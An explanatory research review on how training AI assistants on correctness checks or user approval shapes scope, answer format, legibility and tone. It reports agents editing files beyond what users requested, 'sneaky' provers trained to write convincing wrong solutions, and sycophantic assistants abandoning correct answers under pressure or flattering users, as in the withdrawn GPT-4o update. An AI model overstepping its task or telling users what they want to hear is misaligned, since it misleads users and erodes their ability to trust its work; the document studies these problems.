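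Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, the user asked why a program silently fell back to another option instead of stopping, and whether that might create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with the criticism, edited three files and also made a change the user had never mentioned. All of those edits could have been correct, and a test suite run afterwards might well have passed.

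These rates depend on what counts as an edit. A person checked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documents, not the working program. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule, which counts those changes. After weighting the sample to represent all the audits, they estimated that the person would have agreed with only 55% of the positive verdicts, so the problem could be about half as common under a looser definition.

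The user was also a simulation, so nobody was annoyed. Some people who ask "is there a better way to do this?" hope the agent will make the change. In one continuation, this possibility came up in Kimi's reasoning before the editing began. A program can easily detect that a file changed after a question, but it can't determine from the change alone whether the question was an invitation to edit.

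### Answers in the wrong format

The curt patch in the date example was hard to use because the user had to find where the new lines belonged. Coding agents avoid this problem by editing the files themselves. Outside code, a common problem is a correct answer that isn't in the format the user requested.

Training on correctness checks can cause this. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on school-level maths problems. The reward required a correct final answer inside a box, a common way of marking answers in mathematical text. They then asked the trained model to put its answer after four hash marks instead.

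Before training, the model used the hash format in 95.45% of responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues ran the training five times with different random seeds. In four of the runs, use of the hash format fell by 35 to 74 points, to between about 60% and 21%. In the fifth run it rose by 2.5 points. The same four runs also got worse under two other wordings of the request. Nearly all the responses that omitted the hash format used the box instead, so the model had learned from its reward to use the box and kept doing so when a user asked for something else.

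A developer who tested the model only with boxed answers would not have noticed the issue. When an independent program searched the whole response for the answer, the models trained on boxes and on hash marks scored almost the same, so the issue was not their ability to solve the problems.

The damage doesn't always occur. Chang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with another model, OLMo-2, and two common data formats, JSON and XML. The model started above 97% compliance, and the choice of training format made a difference of less than one point.

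Using the right format doesn't guarantee that the right answer is in it. In a test on harder maths problems, 67 of 500 responses from a model trained on the hash format had the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks. In one, the model worked out −50 and then reported 50. A person reading the whole response might spot the discrepancy, but a program that collected only the text after the hash marks would get the wrong number.

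Correctness checks can also be too sensitive to form. A smaller version of the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 64 points during training when the scorer accepted only answers after the hash marks, but less than 5 when it also accepted answers elsewhere. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from putting the answer in the required place.

These findings are weak evidence for the value of approval, because Chang and colleagues measured compliance automatically and a developer could add the requested format to the reward. Approval might even be a worse signal here, since someone reading a maths answer may not care whether it is in a box or after hash marks, but a program that depends on the format will fail if it is wrong. People's judgement matters more when the request is less exact, such as "something I can paste into an email".

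### What approval adds to automatic measures

Developers can count changed lines, test whether each block was needed, run a linter and check an answer's format, but they can't yet use these measurements to decide reliably what an answer should include. Goel and colleagues tried removing unneeded code automatically, using only the tests an agent would ordinarily have. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but by their stricter standard more than half of what it removed was needed, and about one in nine patches then failed the benchmark's tests. When they asked the models to review their own patches and drop anything they couldn't justify, the models were more careful but found only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks.

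The information that correctness checks miss is mostly about what the user wanted. An extra test might help a maintainer but irritate someone who wanted a one-off script. In a benchmark, the developer's original patch is a useful substitute for the user's wishes, but ordinary requests don't come with one. Better testing therefore can't fully replace user approval, because the person who made the request is usually the best judge of how much it called for.

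But a thumbs-up on the whole answer doesn't isolate that judgement. Answers to a direct question, such as whether the patch changed more than the user wanted, would be much easier to interpret, as long as the people answering have reviewed the changes.

Corrections may be an even better source. In the logs from Google's coding assistant, developers rated 0.6% of turns, whereas the users in SWE-chat pushed back after almost half of their prompts. The users and tools differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Users who correct an assistant are also judging it unfavourably, and they usually say what was wrong. But silence is ambiguous, because a user who says nothing may be satisfied, may not have noticed the extra changes or may plan to delete them later.

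Researchers also need to find out how well people's judgements of scope agree with the automatic measures. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks of code for people to label as required or as over-editing. Only language models have labelled them so far, so we don't know whether a human reviewer would remove the blocks that a patch can lose and still pass the tests.

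## Clarity of explanation

In the date example, training on correctness alone would reward the short patch and the curt patch equally, although only the short patch included an explanation of why the function crashed. Such training does not directly reward clear explanations.

An explanation is legible if a reader can easily follow it and check it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a demanding version of this idea, in which people should accept correct solutions and not be fooled by wrong ones that look similar. A reader can enjoy an explanation that isn't legible by that definition.

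### Training on the final answer alone

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. The model wrote out its working, and a program rewarded it if the final answer was right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the working was largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

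The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. The solutions came from different stages of training, and the contractors were slower and less accurate on the later ones. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to spot a mistake.

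The time limit probably explains part of this, since longer solutions take longer to read, and the contractors might have done better with ten minutes. But many users are also in a hurry, and a reader gains little from seeing the same sum worked out three times.

Kirchner and colleagues didn't ask the contractors how much they liked the solutions, so we don't know whether approval would have fallen too. It probably would have for the unintelligible solutions, but it's harder to predict for a fluent solution with one hidden mistake.

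### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to write for a much weaker reader. They called the large model the prover and the small one the verifier. The verifier had used roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. They hoped that solutions the verifier could check would also be easier for people to check. The training works in rounds:

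1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong. The verifier learns to score the right ones higher, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers have the correct answers, so they know which are right.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly.
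3. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round, so a trick that fooled the old verifier is less likely to fool the new one.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set the problem up correctly but gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but it used the wrong multiplier for Shawna, which is easier to miss when skimming.

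To calculate the reward, a program subtracts the average verifier score for a batch of solutions from each solution's own score. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gains its margin if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Here is an invented batch with an average score of 2:

| Verifier's score | Final answer | Margin over average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
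|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 2.5 | Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the prover loses more reward for the unconvincing right answer in the third row than for the fairly convincing wrong answer in the second. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritized convincingness because training went worse when they put correctness first. But this means the prover sometimes loses reward for solving a problem.

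The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that what fools a small model also tends to fool people. The result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

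However, the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost in keeping a model's answers checkable. According to OpenAI, the game produced about half the improvement that training on correctness alone did.

The method also depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would fix both problems.

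They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, without assigning it a role, which is close to how RLHF uses a reward model. The contractors became no better at judging its solutions. This result also comes from a flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that training a model to be convincing doesn't necessarily make its work easier to check.

### Separate models for solving and explaining

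Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because the model had to use the same text both to find the answer and to convince a reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in its own way and training another to write up the solution.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a solver on correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it was given the right answer and had to argue for a different one.

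Kim and Lee also changed the definition of checkability. They require only that the verifier accept the prover's right answers and reject every wrong one, whereas Kirchner and colleagues required the prover to get every answer right. Under the new definition, a model can be checkable even if it can't solve some problems.

On 1,024 school maths problems, the results were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
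|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. This is partly because the method rewarded the translator for keeping the answer. It is less clear whether the translations are legible to people. Kim and Lee say the translations became shorter and better structured, but didn't test them on human readers.

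The comparison with the ordinary game may also make the new method look better than it is. In Kim and Lee's version, the ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the improvement from correctness training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. They suggest that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. They also used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so the result may not apply to current assistants.

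A more basic difficulty is that when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, just like the sneaky one. A perfect verifier would reject the argument, but a real reader might find the translator's tidy version more convincing than the solver's muddled original. The translator is also "faithful" only to the solver's final answer, so its steps may differ from the solver's.

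### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A similar problem appeared in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the AI company DeepSeek. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, on maths, coding and logic problems without first showing it examples of human reasoning. Its reward depended on whether its answers were correct and whether it put its reasoning between the required markers. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, its average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

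Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response. The model followed its reasoning with only the final answer, where a user might expect a summary of the solution. The format check made the reasoning easy to locate but didn't test whether a reader could follow it.

For the second model, R1, the team selected correct, readable solutions by R1-Zero and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the original base model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

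They also added a reward for using one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The reward is the share of words in the right language, so a response with 180 of 200 words in that language scores 0.9. The developers later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples of reasoning and general tasks, after removing reasoning that mixed languages or had long paragraphs. In the last stage, they added a reward model for helpfulness, which scored only the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning. This reward model was trained on preferences from another language model, so its scores predicted approval without using human votes.

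The table shows the percentage scores at each stage on AIME, on a Chinese maths olympiad (CNMO), and on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| Stage | AIME | CNMO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 |
| Base model fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
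| R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

The model in the second row had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the drop from 77.9 to 59.0 doesn't measure the effect of readability on accuracy. The finished R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on CNMO. It was also better at coding, scoring 65.9% on LiveCodeBench to R1-Zero's 50.0%. So many things changed between the two models that we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by making the answers readable.

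Guo and colleagues measured part of the loss in performance more directly by training a smaller model with and without the language reward. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, while the version trained with it kept to one language, scored about the same on maths and did slightly worse on coding. The loss was small, but the reward covers only a small part of legibility, since an explanation can be entirely in English and still make no sense.

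The AlpacaEval 2 gains don't isolate the effect of clarity either. R1 had a lot of extra training on writing and general questions, and the judge was a language model, as in Yin and colleagues' comparison of training rewards. Guo and colleagues used the helpfulness reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with it could raise the reward while performance on programming problems fell.

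DeepSeek says it chose R1's conversational style mainly to improve the user's experience. R1 uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, and people tend to find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. But DeepSeek acknowledges that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

### Explanations that help wrong answers

A good explanation should help readers decide whether to accept an answer. In a study with 1,626 people, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations do this. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI system recommended an answer, and the participant made the final decision.

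Some participants saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence in it, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the recommendation, and for logic questions, it was a short written argument.

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI systems in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI was right 87.0% of the time, and people with the AI's help were right 74.6% of the time. Those people could have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples where the AI and people were about equally accurate.

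Participants working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In a pilot, also highlighting the words that supported the opposite verdict weakened this effect but didn't make people more accurate overall.

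Highlighted words are quite different from the paragraphs an assistant writes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer test, a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each one, they saw a response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time, though participants didn't know that.

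Some responses gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to sources, or both. ChatGPT had written explanations for both the right and the wrong answers. Participants gave their own answer, then rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether Theta had justified its answer well. They could also write a follow-up question. The results for responses without links were:

| Theta's response | Participants who agreed | Average justification rating | Participants with a follow-up question |
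|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 2.58 | 71.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 5.52 | 28.2% |
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 2.81 | 65.3% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 5.51 | 27.6% |

Explanations roughly doubled the ratings, but right and wrong answers got almost the same score. A developer could easily tell from the ratings which responses had explanations, but not which explanations supported a right answer.

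Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot got each one right, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Ratings might distinguish right answers from wrong ones better on subjects that users know something about. The experiment also compared an explanation with no explanation, so we can't tell from it whether people would rate a clear explanation above a confusing one.

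Explanations that make people more trusting can still be useful if the assistant is usually right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would answer 72.1% of the questions correctly with explanations and 62.7% without. But they would reach 90% by accepting everything Theta said, so this gain doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes.

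### When readers do notice

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and rated them 5.13, compared with 83.3% and 5.59 for the consistent ones. The contradictions made some difference, although the explanations also concerned different questions, which could account for part of the gap. Most participants still accepted the wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself.

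Links to sources helped more. When Kim and colleagues added links to an answer without an explanation, agreement rose from 67.2% to 73.4% for right answers and fell from 78.2% to 68.2% for wrong ones. Ratings also began to differ, at 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones.

Opening the links seems to have made ratings more informative. Participants who clicked on at least one source rated right answers an average of 0.96 points higher than wrong ones, compared with 0.42 points for those who didn't click. Clicking was voluntary, so those who clicked may have been more careful already, or may have already doubted the answer. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links assistants provide. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on any source.

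### Pleasing, checking and learning

Readers might want an explanation to be pleasant to read, to help them catch an error, or to teach them something. An approval rating directly measures whether the explanation pleased them. It would probably also reveal severe clarity problems, such as R1-Zero's mixing of languages, because readers know immediately when they are lost.

A rating is a much less reliable sign that an explanation helped the reader catch an error. Clearer explanations can even lower approval by exposing mistakes. Suppose two assistants each give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The first explains itself clearly enough for users to notice 15 of its mistakes, while users notice only 5 of the second's. If users approve of everything except the mistakes they notice, the first assistant gets 85 thumbs-up and the second gets 95.

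A developer could avoid this bias by collecting ratings only for answers that have passed a reliable check, but those ratings would not show how readers cope with wrong answers. To measure that, the developer would have to give readers both right and wrong solutions and count the readers' mistakes, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

Learning is even harder to detect from a rating, because people usually rate an answer before they have tried to use what they learned. Kim and colleagues didn't test what participants remembered, but their results show how a rating could mislead. Participants rated the justification highly when Theta added an explanation to a wrong answer that had no links. The explanation raised their confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7, while the share who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%.

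To find out whether an explanation taught the user anything, a developer could ask the user to apply it to a new case. In the date example, the developer might ask how the repaired function will read 03/04/2025. A user who understood the fix would say 3 April, and might then remember that the supplier writes the month first.

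## Tone

An explanation can be clear and still make the user feel foolish. The curt patch in the date example opens with "Wrong format string. Use this." Someone who has spent an hour on the crash may read that as a rebuke and leave without asking the follow-up question that would have revealed the American dates. A suitable tone treats users with respect, keeps them willing to continue, and puts criticism in a form they can act on. It doesn't have to be warm; when a student asks whether an essay is ready to submit, the best answer may be a plain "not yet" with two reasons.

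User approval depends strongly on tone, but people also like others to agree with them. Friendly replies often agree with the user, so a high rating may reflect good manners, sycophancy or both.

### Why correctness checks don't record tone

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, work out what training on a correctness check does to the style of a model's answers. In their simplified model, each answer has a style and some reasoning, and the check sees only the final answer that the reasoning reaches. The ideal result of training gives each style a new share of the answers:

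new share of a style ∝ old share × [1 + (k − 1) × m]

Here m is the probability that the starting model solves the problem when it writes in a given style, and k is how many times training multiplies the odds of a right answer. Suppose half the answers are patient, half are curt, and k is 10. If the starting model solves the problem 60% of the time in both styles, the shares stay at 50%. If it solves the problem only 50% of the time in the patient style, the curt share rises to 54%. The formula doesn't include how users feel about curt replies.

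Training a model on a correctness check may also make it slightly worse at adopting a manner on request. When Oh and colleagues trained a model this way on maths, its score for staying in character in role-play fell from 3.19 to 3.06. The score rose to 3.41 when they used the same check but included varied personas in the training prompts. So a developer can preserve a model's range of manners without collecting user approval, but still has to decide which manner suits which user.

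OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 describe tone, relevance and conversational flow as "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks", and credit user feedback for the changes in that month's update. OpenAI was promoting the update, so this is not independent evidence.

### Four personas of one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how an assistant behaves under pressure with how people rate it. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts:

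- The objective persona had instructions to correct errors directly, to hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it, and to skip unnecessary praise.
- The baseline had no added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic persona had to affirm the user's view first and raise any concerns gently.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had to agree even when it had doubts, and never tell users they were wrong.

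They tested the personas on published benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains plain knowledge questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and in this test a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer after the model replied. The remaining rows of the table come from ELEPHANT, a set of social sycophancy tests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
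|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on MMLU-Pro | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct on TruthfulQA after pressure | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Validates the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Tells both sides of a conflict that they aren't in the wrong | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |

The personas were about equally accurate on plain questions, so an ordinary correctness check would not have distinguished an assistant that sticks to the truth from one that abandons it when challenged. A check that includes a persistent user distinguishes them easily, so sycophancy about facts can be checked, although it mostly isn't.

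In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants each talked to one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They then rated statements about the conversation on a five-point scale. The objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It also averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Its respect and satisfaction scores were significantly lower than those of all three other personas, and its trust score was significantly lower than the baseline's.

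About 37% of the discussions ended with a changed opinion, and persona did not significantly affect this rate. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline. Losing some confidence may be a good result of a discussion, though not an enjoyable one. However, the overall effect of persona on confidence was no longer significant once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

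The second study had 198 participants, who each wrote two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from their persona, which could comment but not rewrite, and then revised the email. People who worked with the objective persona added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 to 8.9 for the others, but only the difference from the soft-sycophantic persona was statistically significant. Another language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had helped. Emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality didn't differ significantly between personas. The 95% confidence interval for the objective persona's effect relative to the baseline runs from −0.13 to 0.18, so a large difference is unlikely on tasks as easy as these.

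### What the participants may have disliked

These results show a gap between accuracy and approval, but not that users prefer inaccurate answers. The accuracy figures come from factual questions, whereas the ratings come from discussions of questions with no right answer, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Participants in those discussions had nothing to gain from the objective persona's accuracy. Naveed and Fain collected the ratings only in the opinion study, so we don't know whether people liked the objective persona less when it was helping them with an email.

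The personas also changed manner and agreement together. The objective persona disagreed more, but it also had instructions to be brief, leave out praise and point out flaws nobody had asked about. Participants may have disliked the disagreement, the bluntness or the unrequested criticism, and Naveed and Fain say their design can't separate these. The survey question about whether the assistant "treated my viewpoint respectfully" also mixes manner with agreement, since some people may feel that rejecting a viewpoint is disrespectful.

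The sycophantic personas didn't get significantly better ratings than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust, which suggests that more flattery doesn't always win more approval. One possible reason is that the baseline was already agreeable. When users said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, slightly more often than the sycophantic personas' feedback did. Participants were about equally satisfied with the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona, although the two differed by 51 points in accuracy under pressure. A developer who saw only the satisfaction scores would have had little basis for choosing between them.

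The emails are weak evidence that sycophancy does no harm, because they were short and participants had to do the rewriting themselves. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment on personal conflicts in which sycophantic AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite a study in which it made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions about a technical problem.

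### Training models to be warmer

If friendly language and agreement tend to occur together in the text that models learn from, training a model for one could also produce the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The version they published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), has a more cautious title and an extra control.

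Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies and compared the fine-tuned version with the original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

Warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one illustration, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

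Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Most importantly, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning on these conversations didn't seem to be harmful in itself.

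### Was warmth to blame?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion. They point out that the most direct control is to train on the same conversations with the original replies. They assembled a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three versions: one with the original replies, one with warm replies, and one in which the tone varied with the subject. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on each version.

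The table shows the average change from the three untrained models. Accuracy is in percentage points, and the empathy score is a language model's rating of replies to mental health questions.

| Training replies | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.0 | −0.50 |
| Warm | −5.7 | −6.7 | −5.3 | +0.60 |
| Tone varied by subject | −5.0 | −8.0 | −4.3 | −0.38 |

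Models trained on the original replies lost about as much accuracy as models trained on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss came mainly from a mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

This is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which learned from similar conversations and lost little or nothing. GPT-4o may have improved the old ChatGPT replies when it rewrote them in a cold style, which would make the cold models look better than a neutral control. Or small models may forget more when given ten times as much of this training. Neither team tested these explanations. For now, the claim that warmth causes errors on plain questions looks doubtful, at least for small models.

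The claim that warmth causes sycophancy has held up better, partly because Shi and colleagues tested it less directly. They didn't repeat the trials in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Their sycophancy test measured agreement with users' stated opinions, and the original models already agreed 94–96% of the time, so warmth had little room to increase agreement. When they added emotional remarks to factual questions, accuracy on trivia fell by 1 to 5 points for two warm models and by 4 points for both original models, so there was no sign that warmth made the remarks reduce accuracy more.

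Shi and colleagues also trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. One set of replies was warm throughout. In the other, the tone was direct for mathematics, firm where users pressed for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Neither set reduced accuracy much on trivia or common misconceptions. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models lost 9 to 23 points, while the others ranged from a loss of 8 to a gain of 20. The test has only 125 questions, and warm models trained on the earlier conversations had done better on it than models trained on the original replies. The result is therefore suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that the harm comes from warmth in situations that call for firmness.

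Other work also indicates that warmth and agreement are linked but separable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared 13 small models playing characters of varying agreeableness. More agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic in nine of the models, while one of the other four showed a moderate trend in the opposite direction. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made four models safer even though their language became warmer. That paper is about complying with harmful requests, which is a different kind of agreement from accepting a false belief.

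### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows what can happen when a company relies on user approval for both training and testing. OpenAI says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged and OpenAI's release checks did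 not test for. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and started to restore the earlier version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has also said it will block releases over concerns about a model's personality, even when A/B tests look good.

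The case is good evidence that approval from a short trial can miss serious sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI had combined several changes, including changes to memory, that each looked beneficial alone. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift, but it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

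The case also does not show that correctness checks are better than people's judgement. The mathematics and coding tests did not reveal the problem, while the testers who noticed something were reacting to tone. They had used the model at length and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, so their impressions were better informed than a thumbs-up. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, when it recognised the problem that weekend.

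### The return of GPT-4o

Four months later, in August 2025, OpenAI misjudged its users in the other direction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The Decoder reports that users objected so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

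OpenAI soon made GPT-5 friendlier too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as promising small touches such as "Good question" and saying that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. In effect, OpenAI claimed to have made the model warmer without making it more likely to agree with users, but its announcement gave no details of the tests. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* notes that OpenAI also didn't explain how praising users' questions differs from sycophancy. Whether such praise is sycophantic presumably depends on whether the question was good.

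OpenAI says the complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people, some of whom described a strong attachment to the model. OpenAI also announced a more "measured and grounded" tone in February, fewer unnecessary caveats in March, and more natural everyday conversation in May.

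The episode shows that some people care enough about tone to prefer an older model over its intended replacement. It doesn't show how common that preference was. The protesters were self-selected, and the 0.1% figure may undercount people who preferred the old model, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it themselves.

It also leaves open whether GPT-4o's warmth helped its users. People who used it for brainstorming may have worked better with it, but OpenAI published no measure of that. Others may have missed its tendency to agree with them more than its warmth, since GPT-4o was still known for pleasing people after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

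### Rating tone apart from agreement

A developer could vary the two independently to find out which one users like. Suppose the user in the date example insists that the supplier writes the day first, but the file also contains 04/25/2025, which only makes sense with the month first. The developer writes four replies, keeping their length and layout similar so that these don't affect the ratings, and shows each to 100 people. The table shows how many people approve of each reply, using invented numbers.

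| Manner | Accepts the user's claim | Corrects the user's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80 | 70 |
| Curt | 60 | 40 |

A friendly manner adds 25 approvals when averaged over both columns, and giving in to the user adds 15 when averaged over both rows. A reward model trained on all four replies would learn both preferences and score the friendly but mistaken reply highest. If the developer used only the replies in the right-hand column, the reward model would learn from this example that people prefer a friendly correction to a curt one, but not that they like being told they are right.

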